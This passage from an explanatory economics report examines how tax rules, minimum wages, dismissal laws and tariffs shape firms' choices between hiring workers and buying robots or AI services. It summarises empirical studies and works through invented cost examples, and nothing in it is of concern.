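Payroll was 65% of sales before the tax break. If two stations switch, the factory gains two workers and labor's share of sales falls. If none switch, labor's share rises slightly. The pattern of more jobs and a lower labor share was much stronger at the Dutch firms that adopted robots.

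The American plants may also have spent a smaller share of their sales on payroll. Employment rose by 9.5% and average pay fell by 2.7%, so payroll rose by about 6.5%, while sales rose by about 8%. That would make payroll's share of sales about 1% lower than it would otherwise have been, but the difference is too small to be sure of.

When one firm adds jobs, other domestic firms may lose them. Lawrence Katz, a Harvard economist who commented on Acemoglu and colleagues' paper, cited French research that found automation raised employment across an industry only if the industry faced international competition. An industry adds jobs at home when it takes sales from foreign rivals, but if its customers and competitors are all domestic, cheaper production at one firm is more likely to shift jobs from other firms to that one.

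### Rented AI services

A company that pays for an AI service by subscription or by use generally deducts the fee in the year it pays, as it does with wages, because the fee is a running cost rather than the purchase of a machine. The return to 100% bonus depreciation in 2025 did not change this treatment.

Bonus depreciation helps the company that owns the data center. Firms normally write off computers over five years, and at 5% interest, bonus depreciation lowers the yearly cost of the computers by about 2%. If half of a customer's fee for an AI service pays for computers, and the owner passes on the whole saving, the fee falls by about 1%, or about $600 on a service that costs $60,000 a year. The payroll tax on a worker who costs $65,000 is about $7,000, if wages are 70% of the cost. A firm choosing between the service and the worker would therefore notice a change in payroll tax much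 more than a change in depreciation rules. A firm that buys its own servers to run AI gets the tax break directly, and if it borrows the money, it can deduct the interest too.

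## Minimum wages and dismissal rules

Governments can also change what workers cost without spending public money, by setting rules for employers. A minimum wage raises the cost of a low-paid worker for as long as the firm employs them. Employment protection laws, which make dismissal slower, costlier or harder to justify, cost a firm little while its workforce stays the same but make changing the workforce expensive.

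A minimum wage therefore makes a machine more attractive for any low-paid task, whether the firm already employs someone to do it or is about to hire. A dismissal rule protects the person already in the job but, as in the invented factory, can lead the firm to choose a machine instead of hiring someone new. Most studies find that minimum wages speed up automation, but studies of dismissal rules disagree about their effect.

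### Low-paid tasks and robot imports

A minimum wage matters mainly to firms that pay close to it. The press operator at the invented factory earns about $22 an hour before benefits, more than any state's minimum. In a second invented example, a packer at a small food plant earns the state minimum of $14 an hour. With the employer's payroll tax, the packer costs about $31,300 a year, and a packing machine would cost $33,000. If the state raises its minimum by 10%, to $15.40, the packer costs about $34,500 and the plant buys the machine.

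The plant could also raise its prices and lose orders, or close, and would then need fewer machines. The substitution effect of a higher wage favors machines, but the scale effect reduces output and so the need for equipment of every kind. The arithmetic for one packer can't show which effect is larger across thousands of firms.

Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots*, measured the outcome for American manufacturers by linking import records for industrial robots to confidential Census Bureau data from 1992 to 2021. This showed which firms bought robots from abroad and when. The records cover about 240,000 single-site manufacturers, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs*, and the robots came from suppliers in Japan, Germany and Switzerland.

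States that raise their minimum wages differ from other states in ways that could affect robot purchases, such as their mix of industries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared similar firms in neighboring counties on opposite sides of a state border, where firms share a local economy but face different minimum wages. A 10% higher minimum wage raised robot adoption by about 8% relative to the average rate. Lichtenberg gives 8.4% for the border comparison.

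The 8% is a relative increase from a small base, not a rise of 8 percentage points. If 1% of the 240,000 firms would otherwise have adopted robots (an invented share), a 10% higher minimum wage would add about 190 firms to those 2,400.

Customs records miss robots that manufacturers buy through American distributors, so robots look rarer than they are. This would distort the 8% estimate only if a higher minimum wage also changed where firms buy robots. The sample leaves out companies with several plants, including the big carmakers, which buy many robots but pay well above the minimum. The study doesn't measure what happened to jobs at the firms that adopted robots.

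Studies in other countries have found similar effects. Lichtenberg describes a Turkish study in which medium and large firms used more robots after the minimum wage rose by 33.5% in 2016, and a Chinese study that found a similar response between 2008 and 2012. When Germany introduced a national minimum wage in 2015, plants where many people did simple, routine manual work were the most likely to respond by adopting robots. German dismissal law is much stricter than American law, so a minimum wage seems able to speed up automation even where replacing existing staff is costly.

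The American study provides the strongest evidence among studies of rules that protect workers, because it tracks individual firms' purchases of automated machines and compares places that differ mainly in the rule being studied.

### What machine makers invent

Higher wages can also affect which machines are available to buy. *Induced Automation Innovation* (Hémous, Olsen and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025) studies the companies that invent machinery rather than those that use it. The researchers searched the text of European patents for words such as "robot" and "numerical control" to find the categories of machinery in which automation is common, then counted new patents in those categories from 1997 to 2011.

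Machine makers respond to the wages their customers pay, and many of those customers are abroad. Hémous and colleagues estimated these wages for 3,236 companies from labor costs in 41 countries, giving more weight to the countries where a company had patented most before the study period. Their main comparison controls for economic shocks in the company's home country, so it relies on changes in the wages its foreign customers paid.

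When the wages their customers paid low-skilled workers rose by 1%, companies filed 2% to 5% more automation patents about two years later. If a company makes 40% of its sales in Germany and low-skill wages there rise by 5%, the low-skill wages its customers pay rise by 2% on average. The company would then file 4% to 10% more automation patents. The same companies' patents for other machinery did not change with these wages, which makes it less likely that the increase in automation patents came from strong demand for machines of all kinds.

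High-skill wages had an opposite effect of about the same size, probably because skilled people install, program and repair automated machines, so the machines are less attractive when those people cost more. A policy that raises all wages by the same percentage should therefore have little effect on automation patents, while a minimum wage, which raises only low pay, should have a much larger effect.

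Hémous and colleagues also found that higher minimum wages led to more automation patents in the countries for which they had data. Economists credit Germany's Hartz labor market reforms of 2003 to 2005 with lowering labor costs, especially for low-skill workers. After the reforms, the study found, foreign companies that depended more on German customers filed fewer automation patents than less dependent ones.

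These results suggest that a comparison across a state border understates the long-run effect of minimum wages on automation. If higher wages in Oregon encourage someone to invent a better packing machine, plants in Idaho can buy it too, and the comparison misses any increase in automation that the two states share. The effect may also last longer, because each invention can lead to others after firms have finished adopting existing machines.

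Patents don't show how many workers lost tasks, but a 2025 research brief by Nain and Wang for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, offers some evidence. In industries where tasks are easy to automate, a 10% rise in automation patents was associated with a fall of 1.2 percentage points in the share of wages paid to lower-skilled workers. Nain and Wang found no clear relationship in industries where tasks are hard to automate. The association may not be causal, and it covers automation patents in general, not only those that a minimum wage encouraged.

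It is unclear whether the results for machinery apply to AI. The AlphaGalileo press release *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology* reports that the economists want research on how high-skill wages affect the development of AI. Higher wages for high-skill workers discouraged automation patents when machines mostly replaced manual workers, but they could encourage AI development, because a company that sells software to do accountants' work gains customers when accountants become more expensive.

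### Why dismissal rules could speed up automation

A firm can switch off a machine without giving a reason or paying severance. *Labor Services At Will* (Presidente 2017), a paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, builds a model on this difference between machines and workers. In the model, a firm has many tasks, and the cost of each turns out higher or lower than expected. A firm with robots learns these costs before it decides where to use them, while a firm under strict dismissal law must hire people before it knows the costs and then keep them. As a result, the firm under strict dismissal law tends to have too few workers in good times and too many in bad times.

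In the model, the firm chooses robots when:

(w / ρ) × exp[ε(1 − f)σ² / 2] > 1

Here w is the yearly cost of a worker, ρ is the yearly cost of a robot, and σ is the typical size of cost surprises. The variable f is the share of the firm's units that can adjust their staff freely, and ε measures how easily the firm can shift work from expensive tasks to cheap ones. If the law restricts none of the units, f is 1, the exponential term is 1, and the firm simply compares w with ρ.

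At the invented factory, the worker costs $65,000 and the machine $68,000, so w/ρ is 0.956 and the firm keeps the worker. If strict law covers every unit, costs typically turn out about 30% above or below expectations, and ε is 2, the exponential term of 1.094 raises the product to 1.046, so the firm buys the machine. If costs vary by only 10%, the product is 0.966 and the firm keeps the worker. Under the model, strict law therefore leads to more robots mainly in industries where business is hard to predict.

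The weak point in Presidente's argument is the assumption that robots are more flexible than people. Presidente defends it by saying that once a robot has paid for itself, leaving it idle costs the firm very little, while an idle worker still draws a wage. But a firm deciding whether to buy a robot hasn't paid for it yet, and interest and wear continue in bad years. *Robots and Labor Regulation* (Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto, 2021) describes a model by Martina Fornino and Andrea Manera that assumes the opposite, that firms can hire and dismiss people more quickly and cheaply than they can buy and sell robots. In that model, flexibility is labor's main advantage, and strict dismissal rules take it away. Despite their opposite assumptions, both models predict that strict rules favor robots.

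Presidente tested the prediction with data on robots per employee in 14 rich countries and 18 sectors from 1993 to 2013. He compared countries that changed their dismissal law with countries that did not, to see whether the gap in robots per employee was wider in unpredictable sectors. To keep dismissal law from affecting the measure of unpredictability, he measured it in the United States, the least regulated country, and left that country out of the comparison.

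Volatile sectors gained more robots under stricter dismissal laws. For example, in 2001 Finland gave workers facing dismissal the right to a hearing and gave dismissed workers priority for rehiring. Robot use then rose faster in Finland's most volatile sectors than in the same sectors in Denmark, Norway and Sweden.

However, the law's average effect across all sectors was not statistically significant. The paper is therefore evidence about which sectors robots go to under strict law, but not about whether a country ends up with more of them. Some of the estimates are also hard to believe, because they imply that a reform like Finland's would nearly triple robots per employee in the car industry. When Presidente put wages and dismissal law on a common scale, wages had the larger effect, which fits the evidence on minimum wages.

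### Holdup

Dismissal rules might also encourage automation by strengthening workers in negotiations. Once a firm has bought equipment that it needs its workers to run, they can ask for more pay, because a stoppage would idle equipment that the firm can't sell for much. Economists call this holdup. Strict dismissal law makes holdup worse because the firm can't easily replace those workers.

Presidente (2022), in *Institutions, Holdup and Automation*, a later paper that appeared in the journal *Industrial and Corporate Change*, describes the bargain with a short formula:

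wage = β × [value of output − yearly cost of equipment × (1 − s)]

The workers' bargaining power, β, is the share of the surplus they can win, and s is the share of the equipment's cost that the firm would lose if production stopped. Suppose a station produces $150,000 a year with equipment that costs $40,000 a year, and β is 0.5. If the firm could easily sell the equipment or use it elsewhere, s is 0 and the worker gets $55,000. If the equipment is useless anywhere else, s is 1 and the worker gets $75,000. A machine that did the worker's job for $68,000 a year would be worth buying only in the second case.

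To test this, Presidente treated an industry's equipment as harder to resell if American firms in that industry buy less secondhand equipment. Carmakers and chemical plants buy little, while construction companies buy a lot. The study followed shipments of new robots in 35 countries from 1993 to 2015.

Where the constitution protects labor rights, or where workers have strong representation, industries with hard-to-resell equipment bought more robots. An industry one standard deviation above the average in how hard its equipment is to resell bought 0.2 to 0.4 more robots a year per thousand workers than an average industry, which is a large gap next to the sample average of about 0.5. The share of workers in unions made no clear difference.

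Total investment moved the other way. In countries whose constitutions protect labor rights, investment per worker was about 26% lower in the industries with hard-to-resell equipment. Both results fit the theory, in which a firm that fears holdup avoids equipment that needs workers and buys robots that can do without them. The fear of holdup could therefore increase automation while reducing capital deepening, whereas a subsidy for ordinary equipment tends to do the reverse.

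Presidente cautions that the relationship may not be causal, since the data cover whole industries and other explanations remain possible. The paper tests the effects of unions and labor rights, not dismissal law. Its comparison removes everything that affects a whole country in a given year, including the average effect of that country's dismissal rules. The results support the idea that firms use robots to avoid holdup, but a separate test is needed to show whether dismissal law adds to the effect.

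### Fewer robots under strict dismissal law

Traverso and colleagues ran such a test, comparing growth in robots per worker from 2006 to 2016 in eight sectors of 18 European countries and the United States. Their index of dismissal law at the start of the period averages nine features, such as notice periods, compensation and the right to get a job back after unfair dismissal.

Countries with stricter dismissal law added fewer robots. When Traverso and colleagues split the index of strictness into its parts, they found this relationship for rules that limit a firm's power to dismiss people, but no clear relationship for rules about procedure. This is some evidence that the index measures the cost of dismissal and not just a general preference for regulation.

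Strict dismissal law may make firms more cautious about buying robots because a robot, like any investment, may turn out not to be needed. If a firm buys one expecting orders to grow and the orders don't come, it is left with both the robot and workers it can't dismiss. In some cases the law may also forbid replacing workers with machines.

If holdup matters too, strict law should do less to discourage robots in capital-intensive sectors, where workers have more to bargain over. Traverso and colleagues found this pattern. In their fullest model, the negative relationship was about half as strong in sectors at the 90th percentile of capital intensity as in those at the 10th. In their other four models, the relationship at the 90th percentile was too weak to distinguish from zero.

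The estimates imply that strict dismissal law would go with more robots only in a sector whose capital was worth about 2.9 years of sales. They also imply that the sectors with the most capital relative to sales have about 1.6 years' worth, so the link between strict law and fewer robots did not reverse.

An important weakness of the comparison is that nearly all the evidence comes from differences between countries, because dismissal law changed little within them over the period. Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece went through a severe slump after 2008, and factories that are losing orders rarely buy robots, whatever the law. The study controls for each country's income, education and industry mix at the start, but not for the slump.

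Another possible problem is that countries with strict dismissal laws bought their robots earlier. According to Presidente, American manufacturers used fewer robots per worker in 2013 than those in most other rich countries, despite having the loosest rules. If European firms had already automated the easiest tasks by 2006, their later growth in robot use would look slow.

### AI in large and small firms

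Evidence on AI also comes mainly from comparisons between countries. *Nederlandse ontslagbescherming kan adoptie van AI vertragen* ("Dutch dismissal protection can slow the adoption of AI"; Canton, 2026) summarizes the research behind *Employment protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption*. Erik Canton, an economist at the European Commission, combined a 2025 survey of nearly 15,000 firms with an OECD index of rules on collective dismissal (dismissing many workers at once).

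Each extra point on the index was associated with a 9.5 percentage point lower chance that a firm used AI, after adjusting for the firm's size, industry, productivity and ease of finding skilled staff. For cloud computing, the difference was only 1.9 points and not statistically significant. Canton's explanation is that a firm can move its files to the cloud without changing anyone's job, while AI often requires it to redistribute tasks, retrain people and sometimes reorganize.

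One of Canton's own results fits this explanation poorly. The difference for digital security tools was 9.9 points, as large as the one for AI, yet a firm doesn't usually need to reorganize its staff to protect its network. Firms in countries with strict dismissal law may be slower to adopt several kinds of technology for other reasons.

The pattern by firm size is better evidence for Canton's view. Large firms use AI more than small ones everywhere, but the gap is wider where dismissal law is looser. Among small and medium-sized firms, the differences between countries are much smaller. One would expect this if the law is responsible, because rules on collective dismissal mostly affect employers with many workers to dismiss. Restructuring costs these employers about 2.6 years' salary per worker involved in the Netherlands, and much more in southern Europe.

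In the Commission paper's model, a firm adopts a technology only if the productivity gain covers the cost of restructuring. Some firms grow after adopting AI, and others shrink. A large, highly productive firm may not adopt AI because restructuring costs rise with firm size.

New firms have no existing staff to reorganize, and in Canton's data start-ups were 17 percentage points more likely to use AI than otherwise similar firms. If strict dismissal law slows AI adoption in established companies but not in start-ups, it may partly change which firms automate. Workers at a large company could keep their jobs for years and then lose them to a new competitor that never hired people for those tasks. The law would offer them little help if their employer closed.

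In *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of what drives AI adoption in the European Union, Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026) reach a similar result with different data, from official surveys covering 24 industries in 15 countries from 2021 to 2025. Strict hiring and firing rules were associated with less AI use in industries where workers change jobs often.

Cette and colleagues' result for AI is almost the reverse of Presidente's for robots. Both studies look for the effect of the law in industries where staffing changes matter most, but Presidente finds more robots there, while Cette and colleagues find less AI.

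Cette and colleagues point out that protection could also help adoption, because a firm has more reason to train people it expects to keep. TUAC (2026), the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, argues that looser law raises staff turnover and may hold back technologies that depend on experience. The surveys suggest that any such benefits are smaller than the drawbacks, but neither shows what happened after a country changed its rules.

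The surveys also record whether a firm uses AI but not whether AI took over anyone's task. A company whose staff draft letters with a chatbot counts the same as one that replaced its call center with AI. Strict law might discourage the second company much more than the first, and these figures would not show the difference.

### When the rules changed

A change in the rules is a better test, because researchers can compare the same places before and after. American employers could traditionally dismiss workers for almost any reason, but from the 1970s on, state courts recognized exceptions, such as when an employer had implied that a job was secure. Courts in different states did this at different times, and their rulings arose from individual disputes, not from local factories' plans to buy equipment.

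David Autor, William Kerr and Adriana Kugler studied the effects of the exceptions in 2007. According to a summary by Traverso and colleagues, capital per worker rose at firms in states that adopted them, and there were signs that productivity fell. This combination fits the idea that firms used equipment to avoid the risk of employing people better than the idea that they bought machines because the machines had improved. However, keeping unsuitable workers would also lower productivity.

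As with Patrick's study of state aid, a rise in capital per worker is better evidence of capital deepening than of automation. The 2007 paper described its findings as tentative, partly because employment grew after the rulings, which the theory did not predict. Related research by Autor and others found that statewide employment was up to 1.7 percentage points lower and that outsourcing was higher.

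Firms can avoid dismissal costs by using temporary workers as well as machines. Between 2000 and 2016, Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Sweden greatly loosened their rules on temporary contracts. In *Employment Protection and the Direction of Technology Adoption*, Manera and Uccioli (2024) compared manufacturers in these countries with those in 13 other European countries.

The surveys distinguish firms that introduce new products from firms that only change how they make things, for instance by installing automation equipment. After the reforms, the share of innovating firms that only changed their production methods fell by 10 percentage points, or about a third, while the share that introduced new products rose by 10 points. The total amount of innovation barely changed.

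Firms that wanted to cut labor costs were much more likely to change their production methods, so Manera and Uccioli conclude that looser rules moved firms away from labor-saving technology. A firm that can use temporary workers to cover busy periods has less reason to buy a machine. However, new production methods also include delivery systems and ordinary software.

Rules on permanent staff hardly changed in these countries, so the study can't show what loosening those rules would do. A firm that can't dismiss its permanent workers but can easily hire temporary ones may also have less reason to automate than a firm that faces strict rules on both.

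Traverso and colleagues also looked at rules on temporary contracts and found fewer robots where those rules were strict. If strict rules discouraged labor-saving technology, loosening them should have increased it, but Manera and Uccioli found that loosening them reduced it. The two studies measure different things, but Manera and Uccioli's comparison deserves more trust because it follows the same countries over time. Their result is therefore also a reason to doubt the comparisons between countries on dismissal rules.

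A study of firms in OECD countries, summarized in the University of Marburg's *New Working Paper* (2026), supports one step in the argument that strict dismissal rules encourage automation. It uses 164,048 yearly records of individual firms and changes in each country's law. Under stricter law, firms adjusted their staff less when output changed, as Presidente's model assumes. They also employed fewer people overall, whereas in Bentolila and Bertola's model firing costs slightly raise average employment. The summary doesn't establish whether firms used machines instead.

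### Why studies of dismissal rules disagree

The studies differ in the rules, the technology and the kind of comparison they use:

| Study | Rules | Technology | Comparison | Result under stricter rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidente, 2017 | Dismissal | Robots | Before and after reforms, by sector | More in unpredictable sectors; no clear average effect |
| Traverso and colleagues | Dismissal | Robots | Between countries | Fewer, except where capital is high, when the link is weak |
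| Canton | Collective dismissal | AI | Between countries | Less use, mainly at large firms |
| Cette and colleagues | Hiring and firing | AI | Between countries and industries | Less use in high-turnover industries |
| Autor, Kerr and Kugler | Dismissal | All capital | Before and after court rulings | More capital per worker |
| Manera and Uccioli | Temporary contracts | New production methods | Before and after reforms | More firms that only change production methods |

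Studies that compare outcomes before and after a rule change mostly find that strict rules push firms toward machines, at least in some sectors, while studies that compare countries find that strict rules go with less technology. Both AI studies compare countries or industries with different rules, so they can't show whether the rules affect AI adoption differently from robot adoption or whether the difference comes from the method.

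Dismissal rules may affect investment in AI differently from investment in robots. A robot can take over one station while the rest of the line keeps running, so a firm can install it when the person at that station retires. An AI system for handling insurance claims may change the work of everyone in the department at once. The firm can't wait for them all to leave, and dismissal rules make it expensive to install the system sooner.

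Timing could also explain part of the disagreement, because most workers protected by strict rules eventually leave. If 8% of a firm's staff leave each year, more than half will be gone after ten years, and the firm can then automate their tasks without dismissing anyone. A study of the first few years would find that strict law slows automation, and a study of a longer period might find the reverse. The AI surveys cover at most five years, from 2021 to 2025, when most firms were only beginning to use AI.

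The AI surveys are the most relevant evidence for a government considering stricter dismissal rules, including the new bills on AI layoffs, but they are not the most reliable. They indicate that strict rules probably slow AI adoption at large employers for a while. Evidence from the American court rulings and the European reforms is more convincing about cause and effect, and it suggests that firms look for ways around the rules when they fill new positions.

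Neither group of studies has data on individual firms replacing workers with machines after a change in the law on permanent staff. Researchers could test this more closely in Italy, where dismissal law was stricter for firms with more than 15 employees, by comparing purchases of robots and AI services at firms just above and just below the limit. They would have to separate its effect from those of other rules that start at the same size, and allow for firms that stay small to avoid the stricter dismissal law.

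## Tariffs and reshored production

A tariff, which is a tax on imports, raises the cost of making goods abroad and shipping them in, whereas minimum wages and dismissal rules change the cost of employing workers at home. If the tariff is high enough, a firm may bring the work back, which economists call reshoring. Wages at home are usually higher than in the country the work came from, so the firm has more reason to use machines. Tariffs can therefore speed up automation even if they don't change the cost of any worker or machine already in the country.

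A tariff may fail to increase automation if it also covers machines, if higher costs reduce sales and investment, or if firms wait because they doubt it will last. Studies published in 2025 and 2026 reach opposite conclusions about whether trade barriers lead to more robots or fewer.

### From a tariff to a machine

In the invented version of the Carrier decision, one station cost $45,000 a year in Monterrey, including freight. In Indianapolis it cost $62,000 with a machine and $65,000 with a worker. The 35% tariff that Trump threatened, charged on the full $45,000, would have raised the Monterrey cost to $60,750, which was still the lowest. A 40% tariff would have raised it to $63,000, so the firm would have returned to Indianapolis and installed the machine. A firm that couldn't automate the station would have stayed in Mexico until the tariff passed 44%.

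At a 40% tariff, the machine takes no job from anyone in Indianapolis, because without it the work would have stayed in Monterrey. The United States gains production and perhaps part of a technician's job. At 50%, the work would return even without the machine, so the machine takes a job that an American would otherwise have had.

The evidence for the first link, from tariffs to import prices, is strong. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal (2026) estimate that about 90% of the 2025 tariffs passed through to the prices American importers paid, with foreign sellers absorbing the rest.

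The link from reshoring to automation is harder to establish. *Reshoring, Automation, and Labor Markets Under Trade Uncertainty* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2024) cites research that linked reshoring to investment in digital manufacturing technology among 1,700 firms in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. It also cites a post-pandemic industry survey in which about two-thirds of North American manufacturers said they were likely to bring production or purchasing back to the continent, and about a quarter of those were considering more automation. The survey recorded only intentions, and firms that reshore may be more inclined to invest in new technology anyway.

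Economists expected a stronger effect from the 2025 tariffs. In Perrigo (2025), *Trump Wants Tariffs to Bring Back U.S. Jobs*, Carl Benedikt Frey of Oxford University argues that high American costs give firms more reason to automate, and that AI has made this easier than it was in 2018. Daron Acemoglu predicted that few companies would invest in anything at first because of the disruption. If the tariffs persisted, he expected them to bring some supply chains home, "but they will do it via AI and robots".

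### Tariffs on the machines

A reshored factory often needs imported equipment. The United States bought $11.4 billion of machine tools in 2025 and imported about half of them, according to the newsletter article *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?* (Sun, 2026). American plants build everyday machines, but Sun found no confirmed volume producer in the country for precision grinders or the heaviest forging presses. A tariff on such equipment raises its price without giving the buyer a domestic alternative, at least until someone builds a factory to make it.

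Tariffs already apply to some machinery because it contains metal. In April 2026 the government set duties of 50% on specified steel, aluminum and copper products and 25% on certain goods made from them, with a temporary lower rate for some fixed industrial machinery, according to the law firm Taft's *Trump Amends Tariffs on Steel, Aluminum, and Copper Imports* (2026). According to the law firm Thompson Hine's *President Trump Modifies Section 232 Tariffs on Aluminum, Copper and Steel Imports* (2026), changes that took effect on June 8 revised which industrial equipment gets a 15% rate and created a 10% rate for certain equipment if at least 85% of its steel or aluminum, by weight, comes from the United States. Both changes expire at the end of 2027.

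In the Carrier example, the machine costs $62,000 a year, of which $8,000 is power and upkeep, so its price is $360,000. A 15% tariff that the seller passes on in full raises the price to $414,000 and the yearly cost to $70,100. The worker, at $65,000, is now cheaper than the machine. What the firm does depends on both tariffs:

| Tariff on the finished goods | Yearly cost in Monterrey | No tariff on the machine | 15% tariff on the machine |
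|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | $60,750 | Stays in Mexico | Stays in Mexico |
| 40% | $63,000 | Returns with a machine | Stays in Mexico |
| 50% | $67,500 | Returns with a machine | Returns with a worker |

The machinery tariff creates a job for an American worker only when the tariff on the finished goods is very high. When the finished-goods tariff is 40%, the machinery tariff keeps the work abroad. Bonus depreciation offsets little of the machinery tariff's cost. It lowers the annual cost of the first section's $400,000 machine by about $1,850, while a 15% machinery tariff raises it by $9,000.

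*Tariffs, Investment, and the Missing Trade Collapse* (Ferrante, Prestipino and colleagues, 2026) notes that the 2025 US tariff increases fell mainly on consumption goods and relatively spared capital goods, the equipment and structures that firms use to produce. This pattern should favor automated reshoring, because it raises the price of foreign products but has much less effect on the price of the machines that could make them in the United States.

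In their model, tariffs on capital goods act like a fall in demand, while tariffs on consumption goods and materials act like a disruption to supply. Sparing capital goods from tariffs therefore limited the damage to output but made inflation worse. In the same model, American imports rose in 2025 because of the boom in AI investment. Without the boom, imports would have fallen by 10% and economic activity by 0.7%. Because much of the investment that year was for AI, the national investment figures are a poor guide to how tariffs affected factories.

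Tariffs may soon make robots more expensive. On October 28, 2026, Trump signed a proclamation stating that imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *Robot imports 'threaten to impair the national security', Trump says*). The proclamation sets no tariffs for now, but the commerce secretary and the trade representative must negotiate with trading partners and report within 180 days, by April 26, 2027. If the talks fail, the president could impose tariffs, quotas or fees, or set up a program to encourage production in the United States.

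The mere possibility of a robot tariff could lead factories to buy robots sooner. A factory planning to buy a $400,000 robot in 2027 could avoid a possible 15% tariff, or $60,000, by ordering early. Stan reports that American firms installed almost 38,500 industrial robots in 2025, 12% more than the year before. This increase is consistent with tariffs encouraging automation, but the total covers all plants, including those that never moved abroad. Some buyers may also have ordered early because the government opened an investigation into robot imports in September 2025.

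### Lost sales and reasons to wait

A firm that returns because of a tariff usually produces at a higher cost than before. At the invented station, the cost rises 38%, from $45,000 to $62,000. The firm has to raise its price or accept a lower profit. If it sells less, it needs fewer machines and fewer workers, which is the scale effect in reverse. American factories that never left face the same problem if they buy imported parts.

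Firms have a reason to delay moving production home if a tariff might disappear. York and Durante of the Tax Foundation calculate that customs duties came to 7.7% of the value of goods imports in 2025, the highest rate since 1947. The Supreme Court then struck down many of the 2025 tariffs, and the government has to refund the money. York and Durante estimate a rate of 7.2% for 2026, before refunds. A company that had moved a production line home to avoid one of the canceled tariffs would have paid for a move that it no longer needed for that purpose.

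If the tariff on the finished goods is 50% and the machine is duty-free, returning with a machine saves the firm $5,500 a year compared with paying the tariff. But if the tariff is removed after the firm buys the machine, production costs $17,000 a year more than it would have in Monterrey. If there is a one-in-four chance of this happening right after the move, the expected loss of $4,250 a year slightly exceeds the expected saving of $4,125, so the firm does better to wait.

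Uncertainty about the tariff can also favor workers over machines when production returns. If the firm came back and hired a worker, it would save only $2,500 a year while the tariff lasted. But if the tariff ended, it could dismiss the worker and go back to Monterrey without having paid for a machine it no longer needed. It would still have to pay for both moves, and the advantage of hiring a worker would be smaller in a country with strict dismissal laws.

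### Uncertainty and robots in American industries

Industry data suggest that uncertainty about trade policy is associated with more automation, at least in some industries. *Will Trade Uncertainty Boost Automation?* (Firooz, Leduc and colleagues, 2025), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, uses American data from 2004 to 2022 and measures this uncertainty with an index based on how often major newspapers discuss it. The index rose sharply in the late 2010s, during the trade conflict with China, and reached a record in April 2025, after the study's data end.

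The index is the same for every industry, so it can't by itself show why one industry bought more robots than another. Firooz and colleagues therefore multiplied it by the share of imported inputs, such as parts and materials, in each industry's output in 2004. An industry that began with more imported parts has more to lose when trade becomes unpredictable. In words, their equation is:

log of robots per 1,000 workers = α × (import share in 2004 × log of uncertainty index) + industry effect + year effect

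The industry effect removes lasting differences between industries, such as carmakers' heavy use of robots, and the year effect removes anything that affects all industries in the same year. α then measures whether industries with more imported inputs added more robots than others when uncertainty rose, and how strong that pattern is.

The 2024 working paper behind the study, which uses data to 2018, puts α at about 5.3. To see what that means, take one industry whose imported inputs were 15% of its output and another where they were 5%. If the uncertainty index doubles, the paper's estimates imply these differences between the two:

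| Outcome | Change in the industry with more imported inputs, relative to the other |
|---|---|
| Robots per 1,000 workers | 44% higher |
| Imported inputs as a share of output | 6% lower |
| Output per worker | 2% higher |
| Employment | 1% lower, not distinguishable from zero |

The pattern is the same in data to 2022. The more exposed industries imported fewer inputs, used more robots and became more productive, with almost no difference in employment. Firooz and colleagues think employment barely differed because automation eliminates some jobs and creates others.

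The working paper warns that some of its estimates are imprecise and describes its evidence as suggestive, not causal. It has robot data for only 12 manufacturing industries, so one or two of them could drive the result, and a 44% difference in robot use seems large for a 10-point difference in imported inputs. Uncertainty about future tariffs also peaked while the United States was imposing tariffs on China, which makes it difficult to separate the effects of the two.

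The working paper also tries to estimate how many jobs industries lost through automation. It predicts each industry's robot use from its exposure to uncertainty, then relates employment to the predicted robot use. On this estimate, the 44% rise in robots would go with about 1.7% fewer jobs. But the method assumes that uncertainty affects employment only through robots. Uncertainty could also add jobs by bringing production home, or reduce them by delaying hiring. The finding of almost no overall difference in employment depends less on such assumptions.

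The model by Firooz and colleagues helps explain why uncertainty could lead to more automation even though it gives firms a reason to wait. When imports become risky, buyers shift orders to domestic producers, who automate to keep up. Households also save more as a precaution, which lowers interest rates and makes machines cheaper. With the numbers the researchers chose, these two effects outweigh the value of waiting.

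In the model, unemployment among low-skilled workers rises, and their wages fall because employers who could automate a vacancy bargain harder over pay. When automated production has a smaller share of the modeled economy, however, unemployment falls at first, so the prediction for jobs depends on how much of the returning work machines can do. The model treats any shift from imported to domestic inputs as reshoring and does not represent a firm's decision about where to put a plant.

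### A permanent tariff

Auray, Devereux and Eyquem (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about automation in *Tariffs, Automation, and Business Dynamism*. In their model of an open economy, workers or robots can do routine tasks, and new firms can enter the market. The government imposes a permanent tariff and pays the revenue to households.

Buyers switch to domestic goods, as in the other model, and more firms enter for a while, but each firm produces less and trade shrinks. The cost of producing at home falls relative to consumer prices, which makes robots less attractive, so firms shift routine tasks toward workers. Smaller firms would also have less output over which to spread the cost of a robot. Routine workers gain from the payments and from slower automation, while non-routine workers' wages face downward pressure.

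An earlier abstract of the paper described the slowdown in automation as temporary, while the current one describes a persistent shift toward routine workers. In the earlier version, Auray and colleagues cautioned against treating tariffs as a simple way to rebuild industry. Routine workers benefit partly because of the payments, so they would gain less if the government spent the revenue on something else.

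Auray and colleagues also report that the American tariffs of 2018 and 2019 support their model on the shift of tasks toward routine workers and the timing of new firms' entry. But the period between the tariffs and the pandemic was short, so it is a weak test of whether such a shift would last.

The two studies disagree partly because they examine different policies. Firooz and colleagues study unpredictable trade costs, while Auray and colleagues study a tariff that everyone knows will stay. The important difference is whether firms know what importing will cost them, not just how long the policy lasts, since automation rises even more in Firooz and colleagues' model when the uncertainty is nearly permanent. A firm that automates partly to protect itself against sudden changes has less need to do so under a fixed tariff.

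The industry study also compares industries with one another, while the tariff model covers the whole economy. If trade conflict cut robot purchases by 10% in industries with few imported inputs and by 4% in industries with many, the industry comparison would show the second group buying about 7% more robots than the first, even though both groups bought fewer than before. Firooz and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They cite research showing that trade uncertainty reduces total investment and production, and they do not claim that it raises automation nationally.

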